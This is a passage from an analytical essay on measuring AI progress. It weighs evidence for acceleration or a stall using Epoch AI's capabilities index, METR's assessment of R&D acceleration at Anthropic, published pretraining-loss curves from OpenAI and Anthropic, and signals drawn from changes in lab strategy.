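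Breakpoints should be interpreted carefully. Ho and colleagues also ran their detector on simulated data. Under realistic noise, it usually detected a real doubling of pace within two or three months. But when they simulated steady progress, it falsely detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and up to 54% in the worst conditions. At the average rate, an alarm would have a likelihood ratio of at most 1/0.38, or about 2.6, even if the detector never missed a real acceleration.

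Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) used a stricter procedure. It fitted eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date, and scored each on how well it predicted later results. The analysts first fitted the curves to the oldest few models and measured the errors on models from the following six months, then added one more model to the fit and repeated the process. Three of the four metrics showed strong evidence of acceleration: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, and an index of mathematics benchmarks. Two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others, described these three metrics best. Reasoning models started higher and improved roughly two to three times as fast.

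The fourth metric, an index built from a test called WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted it best. WeirdML V2 gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that labs have not aimed their recent reinforcement learning at such conditions, which would make the acceleration in the other metrics real but narrower than it looks. The other possible explanation is that the index covers too little time before reasoning models arrived, only about a year, to establish the earlier pace.

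In an update with data to September 2026, Epoch AI estimates that the frontier is rising by 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for non-reasoning models. These figures differ from the earlier 8 and 15 mainly because the update sorts models by type instead of by date and leaves out models released before 2023.

### Turning the method round

The same method can be used to look for a slowdown, since the second line can be flatter than the first. One can fit a line to the recent points and check whether its slope is below the earlier one by more than chance would explain.

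How long this takes depends on how often models come out and how much their scores scatter. If the scatter around the line has a standard deviation of $s$, the standard error of the fitted slope is

$$\text{SE} = \frac{s}{\sqrt{\sum_i (t_i - \bar t)^2}}$$

where $t_i$ are the release dates in years and $\bar t$ is their average. Take an invented case in which one frontier model comes out each quarter, the scatter is 2 points, and the true pace falls from 14 to 7 points a year on the day of the first release. After five releases, at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 year, the sum is 0.625 and the standard error is about 2.5 points a year. The fall of 7 is then 2.8 standard errors, which is fairly clear. The last column below gives the chance of noticing the slowdown with a test that would raise a false alarm 5% of the time.

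| Releases | Time since the change | Standard error (points a year) | Chance of noticing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 6 months | 5.7 | 34% |
| 4 | 9 months | 3.6 | 62% |
| 5 | 12 months | 2.5 | 87% |
| 9 | 24 months | 1.0 | Over 99% |

So even a halving of the pace takes about a year to detect. A positive result after a year is strong evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 0.87/0.05, or about 17, which raises a 5% probability of a slowdown to about 48%. This holds only if the analyst fixes the date of the suspected change in advance. Searching all possible dates reintroduces the false alarms that Ho and colleagues found.

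The real ECI would give about the same standard error as the invented case in slightly less time. Between September 2024 and June 2026, 13 reasoning models set records, about one every seven or eight weeks, and a typical one was about 1.2 points from Epoch AI's line. At that frequency and scatter, five records would take only seven months.

A trend line fitted only to record-setting models would miss a complete stall. Records become rarer when progress slows, and if progress stopped, there would be no new records to fit, so the line would keep its old slope. In its April study, Epoch AI also ran its analysis on the best score available on each day. That score would go flat if progress stopped, so this version is better for detecting a stall.

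As of 1 September 2026, the ECI showed no slowdown. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 held the record of 162.5, set on 9 June. The top score rose 7.4 points in the six months from GPT-5.2 Pro in December 2025 to Fable 5, or about 15 points a year. No model had beaten Fable 5 in the 12 weeks since, but one earlier gap between records had lasted almost 15 weeks.

Epoch AI's table can also be used to test for a slowdown in the months after that. It extends the trend line to the end of 2026, with a range that should contain the next record-setting model's score nine times out of ten. For a release on 31 December, the predicted score is 169.9, with a range of 166.2 to 176.3. If the pace had halved in June, a typical record at the end of December would be about 165.9, just below the range. One such result would suggest a slowdown, and two or three in a row would be hard to explain any other way.

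### METR's measurement inside Anthropic

The public index includes only models that Epoch AI or others have been able to test. METR had more access. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and conducted about 15 interviews, and METR published the result on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models.

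The central measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before then, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The data included three unreleased models, Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training ended between July and October 2026 (The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). METR judged overall that Anthropic is improving its models on "well-specified tasks" at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but said a true figure of 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising.

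METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guessed that AI's own contribution to research accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though it thought other causes had mattered a good deal in late 2025. In informal polls, Anthropic staff estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR treated this as very weak evidence, because staff put little effort into their answers and because a faster employee doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor.

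Outsiders can check only part of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence could plausibly be read in several ways. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the cuts make the work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other developers how to achieve it (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)). Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave it an interest in appearing to move fast. METR's independence helps with this, but METR based its conclusions on data that Anthropic supplied.

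The estimate also depends on choices in the analysis. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable choices gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including every developer's models gave 1.4. METR suggested that the gap between 1.4 and 1.9 may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Infobae reports METR's warning that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast.

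Epoch AI's public scores allow a rough check. Anthropic's best score rose by about 13 points a year between Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, then by about 22 points a year, or 1.7 times as fast, until Fable 5 in June 2026. No better Claude model had come out by 1 September, and measuring to that date lowers the second rate to about 17 points a year and the ratio to 1.3. The best score from any company rose by about 15 points a year in the first period and about 18 from September 2025 to June 2026. Some of Anthropic's acceleration was catching up, since it was about three points behind the leader in September 2025 and led by June.

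This probably explains most of the apparent conflict with Epoch AI, which describes the reasoning-model frontier as advancing in a straight line. A second acceleration across the whole field is plausible but not established. METR's study gives a wide range of ratios, but even the lowest, 1.1, would be evidence against a stall, because it would mean that Anthropic is moving slightly faster than before.

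### Reasons to distrust the scores

Saturation is the most obvious worry, because scores flatten near the top of a benchmark, which can look like a stall. Some benchmarks also contain faulty questions, which can hold the best achievable score below 100%. The ECI still works as long as people keep producing harder tests and enough models take them. Without new harder tests, its estimates for the best models would become very uncertain.

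METR's time-horizon measurements are closer to saturation. When the longest horizon was 12 hours, Fox noted in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* that this was near the most METR could measure, because longer tasks are increasingly expensive to build and validate. In an update of 20 November 2026, METR said that AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Flat scores on a saturated test should therefore not count as evidence of a stall until the same models have taken a harder test.

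A deeper objection is that capability has no natural scale, unlike temperature, whose degrees physics can justify. An ECI point comes from an S-shaped curve that the analysts chose for its simplicity. Stretching the top of the scale would make steady progress look like acceleration, and compressing it would make the same progress look like a slowdown.

Whether time horizons show a slowdown can depend on the scale used. Suppose the horizon starts at 1 hour and doubles every four months, reaching 8 hours after a year. If the doubling time then lengthens to eight months, the horizon reaches about 22.6 hours after the second year. On the usual logarithmic scale, the pace has halved, which would count as a stall if it lasted. In plain hours, growth has sped up, from a gain of 7 hours in the first year to almost 15 in the second.

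I don't think this makes the measurements useless, but it limits what they can establish. Progress can be called "twice as fast" only on a stated scale, and anyone claiming a stall has to name both the scale and the trend before the results come in. The close fit between the ECI and the logarithm of time horizons is some reassurance, since METR's scale is based on human working time and the ECI's is not. The objection doesn't apply to a complete halt, because if no new model is better than the best old one, the line is flat on every scale that puts better models higher.

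The objection about easily graded tasks is stronger. The three metrics that accelerated in Epoch AI's study are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and reinforcement learning works well. Labs train hardest on what these metrics test. METR limits its finding to well-specified tasks and concedes that AECI may exaggerate the real improvement. Freelance projects like those in the Remote Labor Index are closer to ordinary work, but people have to judge the results. For now, the evidence against a stall is very good for work a computer can check, but much weaker for other work. Progress on tasks that need taste or judgment could have slowed since 2024 without changing the ECI much.

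Unreleased models can also distort the public trend. If labs always waited three months before releasing a model, the public trend would lag by three months but have the right slope. A changing delay would alter the slope. If the delay grew from three months to nine over a year, the public would see only six months of progress in that year. A true pace of 14 points a year would then look like 7, the same halving as in the invented example, even though progress inside the labs had not slowed.

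METR's estimate of the acceleration is higher than the 1.7 times given in Anthropic's earlier document accompanying Claude Haiku 5.5, because METR could include newer unreleased models. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump at Claude Mythos and otherwise an unchanged pace. Whether Mythos appears as a jump also depends on the index used. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, cites outside estimates that put Mythos on the existing trend of the public ECI.

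Cost is the least explored of these problems. Ho and colleagues leave price and speed out of their model, so a system that spends $1,000 on a problem gets the same credit as one that spends $1. Labs could in principle keep the ECI rising by spending more on each answer while the underlying models barely improved. Reasoning models use much more computation per answer than their predecessors, and Epoch AI lists this among the changes that coincided with the 2024 acceleration.

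Extra computation per answer may explain some of the rise. Five of the 13 record-setting reasoning models are OpenAI's "pro" versions, which use more of it, and GPT-5.5 Pro scores 3 points above the ordinary GPT-5.5. But dropping all five makes little difference to the overall pace. From o3 in April 2025 to Fable 5 in June 2026, neither a pro version, the frontier still rose by more than 13 points a year. Cheaper models are improving too. Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, from a series built for speed and low cost, scored 157.1 in August 2026, more than the best model had scored in early February.

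These comparisons make it unlikely that heavier spending explains most of the rise, but it could still explain a substantial share. Measuring that share would require an index that gives every model the same budget per task.

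## Pretraining loss as an early signal

The ECI scores finished models, so it combines what a model learned in pretraining with what post-training added and how much computation the model uses per answer. Pretraining loss isolates the first of these, and a lab can measure it before reinforcement learning starts. Until November 2026, though, the leading labs almost never published it.

### The formula and its floor

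To measure the loss, a developer takes a text of $T$ tokens that the model did not train on and records the probability the model gives to each token in turn:

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Here $p$ is the probability the model gives to the token that actually comes next, given all the tokens before it. A model that was certain and right every time would have a loss of 0. One that always gave the right token a 50% chance would have a loss of $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. Raising $e$ to the power $L$ gives the perplexity, so the loss is also called log-perplexity. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between at each step. A loss of 0.99 corresponds to about 2.7 tokens, and a loss of 0.76 to about 2.1.

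The standard formula for how this error falls, which a DeepMind team fitted in 2022, is

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}}$$

$N$ is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in the network, and $D$ is the number of tokens in the training text. The term $A/N^a$ is the error from the network being too small, and $B/D^b$ is the error from training on too little text. Each term shrinks as a power law. The constants $A$, $B$, $a$ and $b$ depend on the network's design and the kind of data, and a better training method changes them.

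$E$ is the floor, set by the randomness of the text itself. No model can predict with certainty which of two synonyms a writer will choose or what a programmer will call a variable. The simpler power law in compute from OpenAI's 2020 paper leaves out the floor, but the omission matters little while the loss is far above it.

Near the floor, progress looks slower even if nothing is wrong. Suppose the floor is 0.60 and each year's improvements remove 30% of the error that remains above it:

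| Year | Error above the floor | Loss | Fall since the year before |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.400 | 1.000 | |
| 1 | 0.280 | 0.880 | 0.120 |
| 2 | 0.196 | 0.796 | 0.084 |
| 3 | 0.137 | 0.737 | 0.059 |
| 4 | 0.096 | 0.696 | 0.041 |

Each year, pretraining loss now falls by only a third as much as it used to, although developers still remove the same share of the avoidable error. Someone who plotted only the loss would report a stall.

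Labs have a better way to tell than outsiders do, because they predict the loss before a big run begins. The textbook chapter *Scaling Laws* describes how frontier teams fit the curve on a series of small models and then commit a year of computing time based on its extrapolation. A loss clearly above the prediction means something has gone wrong. Outsiders may see the final loss, but they never see the prediction.

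### OpenAI's flat years and steep year

On 22 November 2026, Jakub Pachocki published loss figures for OpenAI's models going back to GPT-3.5 on the company's site, to support a proposal for common limits on loss. Loss is measured on a fixed sample of the company's own code. According to the post, GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, had a loss of about 0.99, and GPT-4 about 0.91. Models below 0.8 showed what Pachocki calls transformative capabilities in cybersecurity and mathematics. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for more than a year, and groundbreaking results began once it switched to a model at about 0.76.

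Pachocki concedes that nobody could have known beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss. This severely limits the measure's use for forecasting. He expects further transformative capabilities at losses between 0.68 and 0.70 but does not know what they will be.

The curve bends sharply. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the 13 models and put the break in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and about 0.156 a year after it, 7.1 times as fast. That factor depends on the fit, and METR's range is roughly 4 to 10, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

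Part of the flat stretch is explained by the reuse of one pretrained model. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows chips and AI, reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on GPT-4o. A company's pretraining loss won't change while it keeps reusing the same pretrained model, whether or not a new pretraining run would have worked. The published losses fit this account closely, at 0.904 for GPT-4o and o1 and 0.902 for o3.

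OpenAI did train one much larger model in those years, GPT-4.5, which had a loss of 0.876. Scaling still lowered the loss, so the method had not reached its limit. But OpenAI probably would not have reused one base model for so long if its pretraining had been going well, and SemiAnalysis writes of "pretraining problems" that OpenAI has since fixed. It adds that Anthropic, xAI and especially Google gained a good deal from larger pretraining during the same period. The stall in loss was therefore real but largely limited to OpenAI.

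Pachocki attributes the steep fall in 2026 mostly to long-term investments in research and computing power, and less to AI automating the work, though AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of the latest models. Some of the fall must also be catching up after slower progress in earlier years. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, the loss fell from 0.91 to 0.761, an average of about 0.04 a year, which is nearly twice the pace before the break and about a quarter of the pace after it. Extrapolating from 2026 alone may well overestimate future progress, just as extrapolating from the years to 2025 would have underestimated it.

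### Loss set against capability

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with his company's own loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting a model's strength after pretraining, but thinks it has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. His main evidence compares each model's loss with its score on AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. The figures below come from a report on his charts by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

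| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic's internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

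The OpenAI and Claude losses are not comparable because each company uses its own test data and units. The AECI scores are closer to comparable, although Anthropic ran Claude in its best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their public configurations.

The score rose 22 points from GPT-4o to o3, while the loss hardly changed. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower. The difference is reinforcement learning, which OpenAI used on a large scale for o1 and o3 but not for GPT-4.5.

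Loss is still informative among models with similar post-training, where a better pretrained base seems to give a better product. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 are both chat models rather than reasoning models, and the one with the lower loss scores 10 points higher. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Kaplan's summary that loss tends to set a lower bound on capability but no upper bound.

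While OpenAI's pretraining loss was flat, progress at the frontier as a whole sped up. Todd notes that Epoch AI dates the faster trend to early 2024, when people were saying that pretraining had hit a wall. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread opened in 2024, later broke the ECI down by company and found that only OpenAI's models had accelerated that year. The slope for Anthropic's models also roughly doubled, but not until late 2025. Anyone who inferred a general stall from OpenAI's loss figures in 2024 would have been wrong, because the company with the flattest loss was driving the frontier's progress.

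The opposite mismatch appeared in 2026. Pretraining loss at OpenAI began falling several times faster, but a METR research note of 5 December, reported by Techkoll, finds no matching break in either the ECI or METR's own capability index. METR tentatively attributes this to differences in how well models use long outputs. Neither index limits output length, so a model with a mediocre base can score as high as one with a better base if it reasons more effectively over thousands of tokens. OpenAI's models have varied over time in how much their performance depends on the base and how much on long reasoning.

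The same data could also mean that post-training started to contribute less, if pretraining started to contribute much more while total progress kept its old pace. METR does not claim this, and OpenAI's loss on its own code may instead have improved faster than its models' general ability. But the steady ECI of 2026 could hide such a decline, so it is weaker evidence of healthy post-training than it looks.

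Anthropic's loss curve bends less. Claude 1 had a loss of 0.313 in March 2023, and Claude 3 Opus had 0.295 in February 2024. The three Sonnet models followed at 0.279, and Mythos Preview reached 0.250 in April 2026. From Claude 1 to Mythos Preview, loss fell by an average of about 0.020 a year. Anthropic's best release since then, Fable 5.2, has a loss of 0.237.

Anthropic's unreleased models reached a loss of 0.238 in August, 0.231 in September and 0.225 in November. From Mythos Preview to the November model, the loss fell by about 0.043 a year, roughly twice the earlier pace. However, mixing unreleased and released models exaggerates the speedup, because a released model had usually existed inside the company for some time before its release date.

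These internal models also show that loss can give the lab itself some warning. In August, before releasing Fable 5.2, Anthropic already had a model with about the same loss. That model scored 175.8 on AECI, against 179.4 for Fable 5.2, so Anthropic had reached the loss early but not the full capability. The public got no warning, since OpenAI's flat stretch became visible only in November 2026, most of a year after it ended.

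### A stall in both stages

Post-training kept improving models while OpenAI's pretraining was flat, so a convincing warning would require both stages to falter at once. New base models at several labs would have higher losses than the labs' own scaling curves predicted, and more reinforcement learning on the same base model would bring little further improvement.

Microsoft AI (2026) reports designing the reinforcement learning for its reasoning model MAI-Thinking-1 to produce sustained "log-linear climbs" over many thousands of steps. In such a climb, each tenfold increase in training adds about the same number of points. Going from 100 steps to 1,000 might add 10 points, and going from 1,000 to 10,000 another 10. The gain per step therefore shrinks even in healthy post-training, as it does in pretraining. The sign of trouble would be a curve that bends below a straight line when plotted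 against the logarithm of the steps.

A lab also can't keep increasing its reinforcement learning budget tenfold. If reinforcement learning takes 1% of the training budget, the lab can multiply that by ten by shifting another 9% of the budget to it. Once it takes half, doubling it would use the whole budget. Progress would then slow to the rate at which the total budget grows, even if the log-linear law still held. This slowdown would look the same in the ECI as a failure of the method.

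The published figures allow a rough test. Between early 2023 and November 2026, counting internal models, the best loss fell by about 0.049 a year at OpenAI and 0.024 a year at Anthropic. At half those rates, OpenAI would reach a loss of about 0.705 by the end of 2027, and Anthropic about 0.212. Post-training needs a separate measure. Scores rose by 22 points on OpenAI's GPT-4o base in about 11 months, and by 10.5 points across the three Sonnets in eight months.

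The two stages have stalled together if two conditions hold on 31 December 2027. First, OpenAI's lowest published loss is above 0.705 and Anthropic's is above 0.212, on the same test data as in 2026. Second, no two models that either company released during 2027 with losses within 0.002 of each other differ by more than 3 points on AECI. The test is void if either company stops publishing its losses or holds back its training under an agreed limit.

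The second condition guards against a false alarm when loss is near its floor. If losses were flattening only because little avoidable error remained, Pachocki expects that each small drop would bring a larger leap in intelligence, and post-training would still work on top of it. The thresholds are a judgment, and 3 points is not far from the noise in such scores. The test would also miss a lab that released only one model per base. Even so, it would have returned a clear "no" throughout OpenAI's flat stretch, unlike a test of loss alone.

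### What can distort the figures

The loss is an average per token, so it depends on how the tokenizer splits text into tokens. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the published graph may not correct for this. If the new tokenizer split the test code into 5% fewer tokens, each token would carry more text and be harder to predict. GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would then be equivalent to about 0.859 per GPT-4 token, and the improvement over GPT-4 would be about 0.05 instead of less than 0.01. That would remove part of the flat stretch, but the part from GPT-4o to o3 would remain if OpenAI kept the new tokenizer.

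Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, suggests reporting bits per byte instead:

$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{L \times \text{number of tokens}}{\ln 2 \times \text{number of bytes}}$$

A byte is a fixed unit of computer storage, so this figure does not change with the tokenizer. It still changes with the test text, so labs would need to use the same text and keep it out of everyone's training data.

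Microsoft has already compared one of its models with OpenAI's in this way. With OpenAI's permission, it tested the base model of MAI-2 on OpenAI's data and measured a loss of 0.819, close to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which uses the same tokenizer.

That result bears on Toby Ord's worry that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artifact. The test set is small and consists of one company's code. If OpenAI's recent models helped write code like that in the sample, they might predict it unusually well without being better in general. Microsoft's model, developed outside OpenAI, reached a similar loss, which makes this explanation less likely, though the two companies have worked together closely. Anthropic's loss, measured on different data, also had a flat stretch and then fell again. So the flat stretch and the later improvement were probably both real. The factor of seven is much less certain,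 because it depends on the slope of an almost flat line, where a small measurement error makes a big difference.

The recent figures are also hard to interpret, because nobody knows the inherent randomness of OpenAI's code and therefore the floor. OpenAI's unreleased November model has a loss of 0.732, which is 0.029 below GPT-6.2 Astra. That reduction is 11% of the remaining avoidable error if the floor is 0.50, but 26% if it is 0.65.

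Even an accurate loss doesn't measure everything users care about. Google DeepMind researchers point out that a low perplexity score does not prove that a model's answers are accurate, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. For example, a model can be good at predicting a common misconception.

Pretraining loss could also become a less reliable measure because people have started to care about it. If labs agreed to stay above some loss, they would have a reason to make theirs look high, and Kaplan explains that they could do so with almost no downside. 机器之心 lists several methods he describes: changing how the learning rate falls at the end of training, adding objectives besides next-token prediction, and leaving the test data in a slightly different format from the training data. None of these would necessarily weaken the model after reinforcement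 learning, and customers never see the loss. Such gaming would flatten the loss curve while capabilities kept rising, so a flat curve would be even weaker evidence of a stall under an agreed limit.

### Whether training data is running out

Scarce data has long been the most popular reason to expect pretraining to fail, and the AI100 panel repeated in November 2026 that good unused text is getting hard to find. Under the scaling law, a data shortage would slow the fall in loss and limit how far it could go. Suppose a loss of 1.00 consists of a floor of 0.60, 0.20 of error from the size of the model and 0.20 from the amount of data, and that each tenfold increase in model size or data halves the corresponding error. If both grow tenfold twice, the loss falls to 0.80 and then to 0.70. If only the model grows, the loss falls to 0.90 and then to 0.85, and it can never go below 0.80.

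A data shortage therefore creates a second floor on loss, above the true one. An outsider could not tell from the loss curve alone which of the two a lab was approaching. The difference matters because a lab can get below only the higher floor, either with new data or with a method that learns more from the same text.

So far the curves show no such floor. In 2026 the loss fell at both companies that publish it, and at OpenAI it fell faster than in any year since GPT-4. If text were the binding constraint, it should have started to show that year.

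Better methods seem to be the main reason a limited supply of text hasn't stalled progress. Kaplan argues that better algorithms have driven most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including models that advanced the frontier, with less than 10²⁶ FLOP each, and many with far less. If better models don't require much larger training runs, they don't require much more text. Labs can also train on the same text several times, with diminishing benefit, or have models write new training material. Kaplan lists this synthetic data among the things that now use large amounts of computing power.

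This evidence is better for code than for other writing. The supply of good code can grow without human authors because a computer can run machine-written code and discard what fails, but there is no such filter for history, law or everyday conversation. OpenAI's published losses are for code alone, and they could keep falling for years after the company had used up the good prose. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published how many tokens its models train on, or how many of those are synthetic. A loss curve for ordinary prose, measured on a fixed and reasonably large sample, would be better evidence of data exhaustion than all the figures the two companies have released.

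## What a change in a lab's strategy reveals

OpenAI and Anthropic published their loss curves only in late 2026. Until then, outsiders had to guess at pretraining progress from what the labs did. When a lab builds a smaller model, outsiders can't tell for months whether larger ones have stopped improving or the lab has found a cheaper way to improve the small one.

The data for such guesses have improved. Epoch AI has long estimated the compute behind individual models, and its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) added the total compute that each of five labs uses. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* links to a daily archive of job postings at OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic has also had to disclose its accounts to sell shares. The thresholds below are judgments, and each applies to a single lab.

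| Shift | Data source | Threshold | Main innocent explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Smaller training runs | Epoch AI's estimates for each model | The year's largest model gets less than half the training compute of the lab's largest earlier one | Post-training improves models more cheaply |
| Cancelled or renamed flagship | The lab's announcements and archived web pages | No model of the promised name six months after the promised date | The lab uses the big model to train cheaper ones |
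| Computing power moves from research to customers | Company accounts; Epoch AI | Research and training get less computing power than a year earlier, in absolute terms | Demand grows faster than the supply of chips |
| Turn to products or advertising | Job postings; company accounts | Research openings fall by half in a year while sales and product openings rise | A popular product needs people to run and sell it |
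| Senior researchers leave | Author lists of technical reports; announcements | A quarter of a flagship's lead researchers leave within a year, mostly to work on other methods | Rivals and investors offer more money |

The first threshold requires a halving because the estimates are rough. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5's training run used 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The run could have cost as little as $130 million if all three figures were at the low end of their ranges, or as much as $1.2 billion if all were at the high end.

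A lab whose sales costs grow faster than its research spending isn't necessarily turning away from research. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that the company's sales and marketing costs rose 16-fold between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, while research and development (R&D) costs rose about fivefold. Sales and marketing costs include the commission that partners take on each sale, so they tend to rise with revenue, which grew 14-fold. A lab that had given up on research would not have increased its R&D spending fivefold. Selling advertisements is even weaker evidence of a turn away from research. OpenAI serves around a billion people, so it has a reason to sell advertisements whether or not its next model is any good.

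Departures are hard to interpret without knowing where people went and why. Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's chief research officer, wrote after leaving that "pre-training isn't dead". Rohan Pandey, another former OpenAI researcher, thought people were giving up on it before the labs had finished building the data centers it needed. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes both. Counting their departures as evidence against scaling would have been a mistake. Researchers also move for money. Meta's 2025 hiring spree included a $15 billion deal to bring in the head of the data company Scale AI, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026).

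### The missing flagships of 2024

Frontier models grew from 117 million parameters in GPT-1 to about 1.8 trillion in GPT-4, then shrank. In *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, Erdil (2024) estimated that the leading models of December 2024 were about a tenth of GPT-4's size. Labs had also stopped releasing new versions of their largest models. Anthropic had promised Claude 3.5 Opus for "later this year" and then removed those words from its website. Understanding AI noted in *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* that Google had gone a year without replacing Gemini 1.0 Ultra.

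In November 2024, The Information, Reuters and Bloomberg reported that the labs were disappointed with their large training runs. *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains* collects the details, most of them from anonymous employees. OpenAI's Orion had already matched GPT-4 a quarter of the way through training, but the finished model improved on GPT-4 by far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Staff said that pretraining on machine-written text had made Orion too similar to earlier models. Google's next Gemini was improving more slowly than expected, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Opus was not good enough for its size and cost. All three labs were putting more effort into post-training and into having models reason for longer when they are used.

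Many people took this to mean that AI had stopped improving. Platformer ran the headline *AI companies hit a scaling wall*, and Gary Marcus told TIME that "Now it seems like we are stuck". Sutskever had claimed only that the gains from bigger models had plateaued. Altman replied to Marcus that there was no wall. TIME pointed out that almost everyone had something at stake: the labs needed investors to believe in progress, and Sutskever's new company, which had fewer chips than its rivals, would benefit if chips mattered less.

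Jaime Sevilla, the director of Epoch AI, offered a more mundane explanation. After talking with people at OpenAI and Anthropic, Sevilla had the impression that they had expected AI to be writing PhD theses by then, so even a good model would have disappointed them. They may also have been impatient. GPT-4 came 33 months after GPT-3 and used about 100 times as much compute. Only 19 months had passed since GPT-4, and another hundredfold increase would take up to a million GPUs (the chips used for training), more than any existing cluster had.

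Marcus was wrong about progress as a whole. Frontier models' scores on Epoch AI's index had been rising almost twice as fast since April 2024 as before, and OpenAI had already released a preview of o1, its first reasoning model. Sutskever's claim was more accurate, since it fit OpenAI's pretraining fairly well for another year, though not Google's or Anthropic's.

SemiAnalysis responded to the reports on 11 December in an article also called *Scaling Laws*. It said that Claude 3.5 Opus had performed well and scaled as it should, but that Anthropic had kept it in-house and used it to generate training examples for the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet and to help score Sonnet's answers during reinforcement learning. Training a small model on a large one's output is called distillation. It makes commercial sense because Anthropic charged $75 per million output tokens for its older Opus and $15 for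 Sonnet, so a Sonnet with most of the new Opus's abilities would leave little reason to sell the new Opus.

Understanding AI thought both stories could be true. Everyone agreed that Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Opus and then not released it. OpenAI had just begun to charge $200 a month for its best version of o1, so a dramatically better Opus would have found buyers at almost any price. This is a good argument, but it assumes that Anthropic had the chips to serve such a model, and Anthropic later said in its prospectus that it had consistently been short of computing power. Sonnet's scores kept rising without any fall in its pretraining loss, which is consistent with the distillation story but equally consistent with any other improvement in post-training. People outside Anthropic still don't know how good Claude 3.5 Opus was.

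A flagship model can also be late for reasons unrelated to its quality. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* reports that, according to the same prospectus, Anthropic delayed training a powerful new model because of security concerns.

### From GPT-4.5 to GPT-6

OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5, a more modest name than the "GPT-5" people had been waiting for. The reception was poor. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that OpenAI probably thought it was worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model, and regarded this as "a big disaster". But GPT-4.5 beats both GPT-4o and Claude 3.6 Sonnet on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, despite having gone through little reinforcement learning. The extra pretraining had produced a better model, though not at coding, which was what programmers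 were paying for. In June, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* (Patel and AJ, 2025) credited reinforcement learning with the continuing rise in software scores.

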